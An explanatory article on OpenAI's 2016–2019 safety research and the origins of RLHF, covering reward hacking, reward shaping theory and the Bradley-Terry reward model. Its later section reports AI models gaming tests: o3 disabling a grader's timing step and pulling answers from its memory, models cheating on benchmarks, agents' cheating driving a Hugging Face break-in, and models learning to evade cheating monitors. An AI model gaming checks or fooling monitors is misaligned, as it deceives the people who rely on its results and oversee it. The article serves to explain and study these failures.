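# Safety and human-feedback research at OpenAI in its reinforcement learning years, 2016 to 2019, and how it led to RLHF

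## Who did safety research at OpenAI in its reinforcement learning years?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two examples of that behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and the system then practises until it gets high scores from that network. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and most companies that build chatbots now use it or a method descended from it.

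The idea of learning from human preferences is older than OpenAI, but a handful of researchers there did much of the work that made it practical between 2016 and 2019. They expected AI systems to become far more powerful, and they worried that nobody knew how to give such a system the goals its makers intended. This is the problem of alignment, or making an AI system try to do what its operators or users want. The same researchers also worked on ways to supervise a system on questions too hard for its supervisors, and on agents that could learn without causing accidents.

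### OpenAI from 2016 to 2019

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and its founders promised to spread the benefits widely. A staff notice from about the start of 2017, OpenAI's *Team update*, put the headcount at 45. That July, Dario Amodei, who ran the safety work, told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the number was about 55. He named Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as the main donors.

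Most of the laboratory worked on reinforcement learning (RL), training programs by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Amodei thought this emphasis set OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, apart from the rest of the field. One early project, Universe, let programs play thousands of browser games from the pixels on the screen. Amodei liked it as a test bed for safety because researchers could train a program on one racing game, move it to another, and watch how it misbehaved. Universe didn't work very well, because the many copies of the program ran out of step with one another, which made learning difficult. By mid-2017 OpenAI was moving on to a replacement.

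The bigger projects came later. One team built OpenAI Five, a set of programs that played the team video game Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Another used training in simulation to teach a robotic hand to turn a block in its fingers. In a talk that same month, Geoffrey Irving, then a senior member of the safety group, called these "hero tasks", meaning that a team tries something hard and learns along the way. *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), the slides for his talk, divided the organisation into capability, safety and policy branches.

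In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The company could raise money from investors but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round.

### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

The program that learns is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state, such as the pixels on a game screen, chooses an action, and gets back a number, the reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. In *PhD or programming?*, Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on the safety team, gave Wiblin and Harris (2018) two typical examples of a reward, the score in a video game and the distance a simulated robot runs in ten seconds.

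The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In practice, it is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each possible action.

An agent that always grabbed the biggest immediate reward would do badly at any game that calls for patience. So the agent aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for a little less:

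G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number just under 1. If γ is 0.99, a point received a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point received now.

Policy-gradient methods, the family that OpenAI mostly used, improve the policy directly. The agent begins by acting more or less at random. After it has played for a while, the training program works out the return that followed each action and adjusts the network accordingly:

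change in θ = α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, α for the size of each adjustment, and b for a baseline, the return the agent would normally expect from state s. The last term is the direction in which to change θ so that the policy π becomes more likely to choose action a in state s. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability and usually ends up with 10 points. If it goes left and gets 14, that is 4 more than the baseline, so the update makes left a little more likely. If it gets 7, the update makes left less likely. After millions of these updates, the agent can become very good at collecting reward, but the procedure does not check whether the reward function captures what its designers wanted.

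A few lucky games can push the policy a long way in a bad direction, and much of the research of the period went into preventing that. Three of the resulting algorithms turn up in the safety papers:

- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the baseline b, while several copies of the agent play in step.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) looks for the best improvement it can make without moving the new policy's probabilities more than a fixed distance from the old one's. It measures the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
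- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which OpenAI published in 2017, gets a similar restraint more cheaply, by removing the gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20 per cent, in one round of updates.

The safety group used A2C for Atari games, TRPO for simulated robots and, later on, PPO for text.

### Pretrained language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing by comparing its prediction at every position with the word that actually followed and adjusting the model accordingly. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. To generate text, a program picks a word from the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

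OpenAI announced GPT-2, its best-known model of these years, in February 2019. The largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on text from some eight million web pages. Developers call such a model "pretrained" because they usually treat learning to predict text as a first stage. They can then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller amount of material chosen for a particular job.

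A language model is already a policy in the reinforcement learning sense. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and an episode ends when the passage does. But the model lacks a reward, because a summary has no measure of success comparable to winning a game of Dota.

### The safety team

Dario Amodei came first, joining OpenAI around July 2016 by his own account. OpenAI listed him among its new arrivals that August. He had a doctorate in physics from Princeton and had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before moving to Google. There he and a colleague, Chris Olah, started the paper that became *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, partly to put off another project, as he recalled in a conversation among the founders of Anthropic. In November 2017, TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* gave his title as team lead for safety research. He later led the building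 of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as vice president of research while still heading several safety teams, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*.

Paul Christiano, one of the paper's co-authors, was a Berkeley doctoral candidate when he arrived. Brockman welcomed him in *Team update* as someone who had written extensively about AI safety, and the staff notice of early 2017 listed him among the interns who had become full-time employees. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) is the best first-hand history of the work. He had been writing about training AI on human evaluations since 2015, and Amodei was his manager in 2017.

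When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, both the Foundation and Axios, in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), wrote that he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. But in his own post, Christiano wrote that he took over the team only after Irving left for DeepMind.

In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that the safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, and that a third person would join in a few weeks. That was almost certainly Irving, since Christiano says Irving arrived in the middle of that year. Irving had worked at Google Brain on getting neural networks to prove theorems. He wanted to begin with RLHF and then go beyond it, and in 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. OpenAI was building GPT-2 at the same time, so his team had to write much of its own infrastructure.

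Tom Brown's role is less clear. He had co-founded a start-up called Grouper, and the early-2017 notice lists him among the new staff. He was an author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, but Amodei left him out when counting the safety team's members a month later. At some point he also worked on attacks against machine learning systems at Google Brain, according to The Org's *Tom Brown*. In 2019 he was an author of the GPT-2 preference paper.

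Ziegler had left a doctorate at Stanford after two weeks, then spent about six weeks reading and reimplementing papers from a list of about fifty that Josh Achiam, another member of the safety team, had compiled. In the episode of November 2018 he said he had been at OpenAI for about four months, which puts his arrival around the middle of that year. The team then had about six people, with a couple more due to join, and was hiring an ordinary software engineer for jobs such as building a website to collect human judgements. Most of its projects occupied one or two researchers. According to METR's *Daniel Ziegler*, he spent three years at OpenAI.

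Papers are the firmest evidence of when three others were at OpenAI. Jeffrey Wu helped write the GPT-2 report, published in February 2019, and he and Nisan Stiennon both helped write the preference paper published that September. Amanda Askell, a philosopher by training, wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* with Irving. ML Anthology's page *Irving, Geoffrey* lists that paper under 2019.

Jan Leike contributed to this research while working for a competitor. The Future of Life Institute (2017) described him in February 2017 as a Google DeepMind researcher, and in June he was second author, after Christiano, on the human-preferences paper. The two laboratories were on good terms about safety, and Amodei described their views of it as quite similar. Leike joined OpenAI after 2019 and took over the team when Christiano left at the start of 2021. By then Amodei had also left, to found Anthropic.

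By April 2019 the safety branch had grown enough for Irving to divide it into four subteams. Reflection, which he led according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, tried to teach AI systems what people want by asking people questions. Clarity tried to interpret what happens inside neural networks. Robustness worked on what can still go wrong when the objective is right, including accidents during training. Achiam and his colleague Alex Ray published a set of tests for that problem in November 2019. Foresight studied how networks improve as they grow.

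Dario Amodei told the blogger jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, that an intelligent system has to make predictions, act on them, and have complex goals, and that research had concentrated on the first two. He thought that if AGI arrived while specifying goals was still a new skill, people might specify them badly. So he wanted safety researchers to do machine learning that would be worth doing anyway, with experiments that could show when they were mistaken.

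Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he and Amodei had disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about what happens when a well-behaved model gets bigger. Amodei expected the good behaviour to carry over. Irving expected some sort of break once systems passed human level, beyond what any of the training data could cover.

### The main publications, 2016 to 2019

- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three others, a catalogue of ways in which learning systems can cause accidents. Amodei was still at Google.
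- December 2016: *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, a blog post by Jack Clark and Amodei about a boat-racing agent that scored well without finishing the race.
- June 2017: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, written with DeepMind, on training agents from human comparisons.
- May 2018: *AI Safety via Debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, on having two agents argue in front of a human judge.
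- October 2018: *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, on splitting hard questions into easier ones.
- November 2018: *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, a mostly DeepMind paper with Irving and Amodei among its authors.
- February 2019: *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Askell, a case for testing such schemes on real people.
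- September 2019: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu, Brown, Alec Radford, Amodei, Christiano and Irving, which applied the 2017 method to GPT-2.

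## What goes wrong when a reward is written by hand?

A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward function, and in 2016 a programmer usually wrote it. Video games seem to make this unnecessary because they already keep score. OpenAI's researchers used game scores as rewards in an internal benchmark of racing games in Universe, and one of those games became a well-known example of how a reward can go wrong.

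### The boat in the lagoon

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players understand that the goal is to finish quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. But the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets laid out along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Clark and Amodei, explains that the researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing.

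The agent found an isolated lagoon containing three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It learned to steer in a large circle, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally. The learning algorithm had worked, but the score was the wrong thing to maximise.

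Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies, besides taking more care over rewards:

- The agent could copy human demonstrations and do without a written reward. Nearly everyone tries to finish the race, so an imitator would too.
- People could judge the agent's attempts, or even share the controls with it. A very small amount of this feedback, they thought, might have stopped the circling.
- The agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for the new one, much as a person who has played other racing games would.

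Clark and Amodei admitted that these methods might have shortcomings and described two, both involving inferred rewards. An agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly infer that the penalty is also small in a setting where leaving the road is dangerous. And if a neural network infers the reward, it may assign high values to odd situations that match no sensible goal. The second weakness applies just as much to a network that learns its reward from human feedback, and agents playing Atari games were exploiting such networks by 2018. They did not mention the main limit of imitation, which is that an agent trained only to copy people is not rewarded for outperforming them.

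### Five kinds of accident

Six months before the boat post, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had already described this sort of failure. They wanted to discuss accidents in machine learning without starting from superintelligent machines, which they thought led to speculation that lacked precision. So they set out five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

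- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and its reward takes no account of vases.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside a stray phone, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
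- Robustness to distributional shift: the robot takes cleaning methods that it learned in an office and uses them on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

With side effects and reward hacking, the designers have given the agent the wrong objective, so even perfect learning leads to harm. With scalable oversight, they have a way to judge the behaviour, but it isn't practical to use it often. Safe exploration, which OpenAI studied experimentally in 2019, and distributional shift are about agents that have the right objective but cause harm through what they do while learning or what they fail to learn.

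The boat is a case of reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues listed six sources of it, and the one that fits best is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Their example was a cleaning robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses. Bleach use normally rises with the amount of cleaning, but the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. In CoastRunners, a high score presumably went along with good racing when people played in the ordinary way. The agent searched much harder for points and found a place where it could score highly without racing well.

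Another of the six sources matters more for capable systems. The reward has to be computed somewhere, such as in a sensor or a program, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with that process. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to manipulate or coerce that person.

### Why circling pays

Some invented numbers show why circling can be the best strategy. Suppose a race lasts at most 120 seconds, each target is worth 10 points, and finishing is worth 100. The boat reaches the lagoon after 10 seconds. Each lap there takes 5 seconds, and the boat hits three targets for 30 points. The rest of the course takes 50 seconds and has eight targets.

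| Strategy | Points from targets | Points for finishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the finish | 8 × 10 = 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Circle until time runs out | 22 laps × 30 = 660 | 0 | 660 |
| Circle for 12 laps, then finish | 12 × 30 + 80 = 440 | 100 | 540 |

Circling scores the most by a wide margin. Offering a bigger prize for finishing only partly fixes this. Once the prize is above 220 points, the third strategy becomes the best, so the boat circles for a minute and crosses the line as time runs out. No prize is large enough to make it go straight to the finish, because the third strategy earns the same prize plus 360 points. Amodei and colleagues listed a cap on the total reward as one possible defence. With a cap of 180 points, the boat would reach the limit after six laps, 20 seconds sooner than it would by finishing.

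The problem is that each lap returns the boat to the same place, with the same targets ahead of it and 30 more points.

An agent that gets points only at the end of a task may wander for a very long time before it reaches the end by chance, so researchers add extra rewards along the way, which they call "shaping". In a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a warning from 1998 about a program that two researchers were training to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

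The slides explain a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who worked out which extra rewards are harmless. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be thought of as a height. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent then gets the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If γ is 1, the agent gains points for moving to a higher potential and loses the same number for moving back. Suppose three places around the lagoon have potentials of 10, 20 and 30. A lap through them gives extra rewards of +10, +10 and −20, which sum to zero. Over a whole race, the extra rewards add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every way of ending the race has the same potential, that sum is the same for every route, so the extra rewards can't change which route is best.

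The rule also holds when γ is below 1. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and let Q′(s, a) be the same quantity once the designer has added the extra rewards. Then

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, whichever action was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

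The targets in CoastRunners break this rule. To satisfy it, the boat would have to lose 10 points whenever a target reappeared, and a lap would then earn nothing. *Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, treated the targets as badly designed shaping. But by OpenAI's account the game had no direct reward for progress, so the targets were more than an addition to an existing reward. Potential-based shaping keeps careless additions from distorting a correct reward, but it doesn't help a designer who has no correct reward to start with.

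### Is this just a bug?

Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives have common causes, such as goals that the agent can observe only in part. They anticipated the objection that such objectives reflect "failures in competence by individual designers". A sceptic could make the same objection about the boat, because rewarding distance along the course could have fixed the problem.

By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of agents exploiting loopholes in their tasks. One agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. They blamed the task specification for such cases, not the learning algorithm. But they pointed out that a better algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so designers have to specify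 tasks more exactly as agents improve. Designers also cannot simply forbid surprising solutions, because some are useful. The same kind of search led AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a move against Lee Sedol that astonished experts and helped it win.

Later theory gave the reply more force. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy, meaning a reward function that stands in for the true one. Write J₁(π) for the return that policy π can expect under the true reward, and J₂(π) for its return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

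J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

That is, switching from π′ to π improves the proxy score and makes the true outcome worse.

They illustrated this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. Giving 1 for every room is safe if the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

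Their main theorem covers any set of policies that includes all small variations on some policy, such as all policies that may choose actions at random. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with the rewards as weights. If two such sums have weights that point in different directions, some small change in behaviour always raises one and lowers the other. The theorem also covers policies that do well on the proxy, so looking only at those does not help.

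If the agent can choose from only a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected.

Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, because the agent may never find the bad policy. Their definition also counts harmless cases. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on its proxy and very well on the true reward, but nobody expects it to do that. Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it fully gives a worse true result than the reference policy did.

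A designer can usually close a loophole in a reward after seeing it, but can't guarantee in advance that there are none without writing a reward that ranks all possible behaviour correctly. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which another team optimised deliberately flawed proxy rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. That claim is much harder to defend now that developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes tests.

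METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, reported tests of OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on METR's broad suite of software tasks. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it cheated in every run. One possible reason for the difference is that on RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring function. In one case, METR asked for a fast program to run on a graphics chip. o3 wrote code that disabled a step the grader needed to measure the running time, then searched the grader's memory for the correct answer and returned it.

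METR compared o3's cheating with CoastRunners. The agent steering the boat had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was cheating. But when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. In 2016 Clark and Amodei hoped that an agent with a common-sense idea of the goal would pursue it, but o3 seems to show that a model can understand the goal and still not pursue it.

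Two coding benchmarks distinguish a model's willingness to cheat from its need to. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) contains tasks that nobody can pass honestly, so every pass is a cheat. Frontier models often passed, and stronger models generally cheated more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks that do have honest solutions, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, while a hidden set checked whether the same features worked together. Every frontier agent did about as well as possible on the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. These findings are compatible because a stronger model can do more of the work properly, which narrows the gap in SpecBench, but may also be better at finding a way to cheat when no honest solution exists.

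Cheating has also begun to distort measurements of what models can do. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR was trying to estimate the length of the tasks that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. According to R&D World, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

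In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its agents' attempts to cheat on their tasks by looking up solutions online were a primary driver of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Developers could train a second model, a monitor, to detect cheating and penalise the first model when it is caught. METR warned that this may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and said OpenAI had sometimes seen this happen. It suggested using the monitor to find the exploit and then fixing the scoring function instead of punishing the model. A careful designer would have done much the same for the boat, but the monitor makes the problem easier to notice. This approach also depends on having a scoring function to fix, and nobody has a satisfactory one for a task such as writing a good summary.

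## How can an agent learn a goal from human comparisons?

Most people can tell a good summary from a bad one but couldn't write a formula for the difference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) designed a training method for goals of this kind, but tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, not text. The method is RLHF, with people comparing short video clips of behaviour.

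### Tasks that people can judge but not perform

Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. To reward a robot for either, a programmer would have to calculate the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't obvious which readings indicate a well-scrambled egg. Copying human demonstrations, as Clark and Amodei suggested for the boat, can avoid a written reward. So can inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. But both methods require a person who can do the task, and people can't easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape.

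The team's best-known example was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. Anyone can see whether Hopper has done a backflip. For comparison, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for it by hand, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reproduces:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

None of these terms refers to landing upright. Hopper learned to flip with this reward, but much less elegantly than when it learned from human choices.

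Deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person act as the reward function and score everything the agent does would take far too much time. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that worked with non-expert judges, worked on large problems and used little of anyone's time. They had people judge a small sample of the behaviour and used a reward model, which they called a reward predictor, to score the rest.

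### The three processes

Three processes run side by side, and none has to wait for another to finish:

1. The agent acts in its environment. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person to compare.
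3. A training program adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the answers.

The first process is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward function keeps changing. The researchers chose policy-gradient methods because these had already worked with changing rewards. The only standard setting they changed was the entropy bonus in TRPO, the algorithm that trained the robots. This bonus gives the policy a small extra reward for varying its actions. Without enough of it, the policy might settle on one behavior before the reward model had finished changing.

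In the second process, the labelers, who were mostly contractors, could answer that the left clip was better, the right clip was better, the two were tied, or they couldn't tell. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average. Their instructions told them to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in it, so an agent deserved no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. Labelers had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it.

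The third process turns these choices into a reward for every moment. The reward model outputs one number, based on the last four frames of the game for Atari and on the current observation and action for the robots. The comparisons don't show which moment in a clip was good, so the network has to learn rewards for individual steps that, added up over each clip, account for the choices people made.

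The reward model needs some human comparisons before the agent can learn anything useful from it. In Atari, the researchers first trained the reward model on 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's random play, to make the policy less likely to pick up bad habits it could never unlearn. They then requested comparisons at a rate roughly proportional to 5 million/(T + 5 million), where T is the number of frames played. By 45 million frames, the rate had fallen to a tenth of its starting value. They kept requesting some comparisons throughout training because an improving agent reaches situations that did not occur in earlier clips. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight.

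Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) pointed out in DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback*, that this arrangement separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. In the driving game Enduro, for example, the normal aim is to overtake other cars, but the researchers trained an agent to drive level with them by preferring clips in which it did so.

Leike and colleagues said that a person has to review only about 0.1 per cent of the agent's behaviour, but the figure in the paper was less than 1 per cent. The paper's figure fits the Atari runs better. In a run with 5,500 comparisons, people see 11,000 clips of 25 steps each, which is 275,000 of the run's 50 million steps, or 0.55 per cent.

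### From a choice to a reward

To learn from comparisons, the reward model has to make a prediction that an answer can confirm or contradict. Let R₁ be the total reward it predicts over all the steps of the first clip, and R₂ the total for the second. The predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths. Here the strength of a clip is exp(R), so its chance of winning depends only on the difference between R₁ and R₂.

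Chess ratings work in the same way. The Elo system gives each player a number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts how often the stronger one will win. The ratings come entirely from the results of games, with no direct measure of skill. In the 2017 method, the clips are the players, each human judgement is a game, and a clip's predicted total reward is its rating. Unlike a rating list, the reward model can also rate clips that nobody has compared.

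If the reward model predicts a total reward of 2.0 for one clip and 1.0 for another, their strengths are e^2.0 = 7.39 and e^1.0 = 2.72. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then 7.39/10.11, or 73.1 per cent. A gap of 1.0 in total reward corresponds to about 174 points on the Elo scale.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted this figure to allow for human error. The formula implies that people almost never choose the worse clip when the gap is large, but people sometimes press the wrong key or lose concentration even when the answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which changes the probability to 0.9 × 73.1 + 0.1 × 50, or 70.8 per cent.

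When the answer arrives, the training program calculates a loss, a number that is larger when the prediction was worse. The method uses the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂)

Here P₂ is the probability that the person prefers the second clip, and μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. A tie counts as half for each. For the two clips in the example, the possible results are:

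| Answer | μ₁ | μ₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first clip is better | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| The second clip is better | 0 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Can't tell | – | – | The program discards the pair |

Training changes the network's weights to reduce the total loss over the stored answers. If the person chose the first clip, the update widens the gap between the totals a little. If the person chose the second, the update narrows the gap and is more than twice as strong, because the prediction was further off. A tie also narrows the gap, since the loss for a tie is smallest when the totals are equal.

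The allowance for random answers matters most when the reward model is confident. Suppose the predicted totals differ by 10 and the labeler hits the wrong key. Without the allowance, the loss would be about 10, and this one mistake could outweigh dozens of correct answers. The allowance keeps the probability of either answer from falling below 5 per cent, so the loss can't exceed 3.0.

The formula assumes that a viewer doesn't care when in a two-second clip something good happens, because it adds up the rewards without discounting later ones. It also assumes that a person's judgement of a clip is a sum of judgements of its moments. This still allows some preferences about the clip as a whole. In the instructions for Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, being near the target for a while and far away for a while counted as worse than staying at a middling distance throughout.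 A sum can express this if the penalty for being away from the target grows faster than the distance.

### Training a reward model on a few hundred answers

A neural network can memorise a few hundred comparisons without learning anything that applies to new clips. The researchers took several precautions against this. First, they trained three reward models instead of one. Each trained on its own random sample of the answers, which was as large as the full set but could include the same answer more than once. Such a sample leaves out about 37 per cent (1/e) of the answers, and the researchers held back the same share of the data from each model to test it.

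If a network's loss is much higher on the held-back answers than on the answers it trained on, it has probably memorised accidents in the data. The usual remedy is regularisation. The researchers added a penalty for large weights to the loss, and adjusted the penalty during training to keep the loss on held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. On some tasks, including Atari, they also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any one part.

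The comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward. The two clips in a pair are the same length, so adding 5 to the reward for every step would raise both totals equally and change none of the predictions. The researchers therefore shifted and rescaled each network's rewards to a fixed average and spread before averaging the three. They gave the final reward a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, where the smaller value let them keep the learning settings that already worked with real game scores.

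### Choosing which clips to show

The program also uses the three networks to choose which pairs of clips people compare. It collects ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict which clip in each pair a person would prefer, and shows people the pairs on which the predictions vary most. According to the NeurIPS proceedings version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the candidates come from the agent's latest behaviour.

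A human answer is probably more useful when the networks disagree about a pair of clips than when they all rate the pair as close. Suppose three networks give the first clip in one pair a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of winning. At least two of them must be wrong, and an answer will help to correct them. If all three give 50 per cent for another pair, they predict that its clips are about equally good, and another answer would probably change little.

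Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it was worse than choosing pairs at random. The networks may all be wrong in the same way, and then they won't disagree. It would be better to estimate how much the answer to each comparison would improve the agent, but the researchers left that for later work.

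### Why not ask for scores?

Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when they compared clips than when they scored them, especially on the robot tasks. A score out of ten seems to contain more information than a choice between two clips, but unlike a comparison, it requires the labeler to keep a scale in mind. A labeler who gives a clumsy hop a 6 in the first ten minutes may give a better hop a 5 an hour later, after seeing some good ones.

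Comparisons are also easier for the network to predict than scores. Rewards on the robot tasks vary a great deal in size, and a network predicting exact amounts has to get that scale right. With simulated feedback on those tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced the game's rewards to little more than positive or negative, neither method was consistently better.

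If a labeler always prefers one clip to another, the comparisons don't show whether that clip is slightly or vastly better. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of the gap from how often people choose each clip, so the estimate depends partly on their disagreements and mistakes. When the answers are perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, and only regularisation keeps the gap from growing indefinitely.

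Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) warned in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that comparing two clips may also take more time and mental effort per answer than judging one, even though fewer answers are needed. The researchers training the reward model had to compromise on clip length. People needed time to understand even the shortest clips, and beyond a certain point their judging time grew steadily with clip length. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clip length at which this steady growth had begun.

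### Earlier methods

Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had tried the basic approach before, and much of it can be found in three earlier methods.

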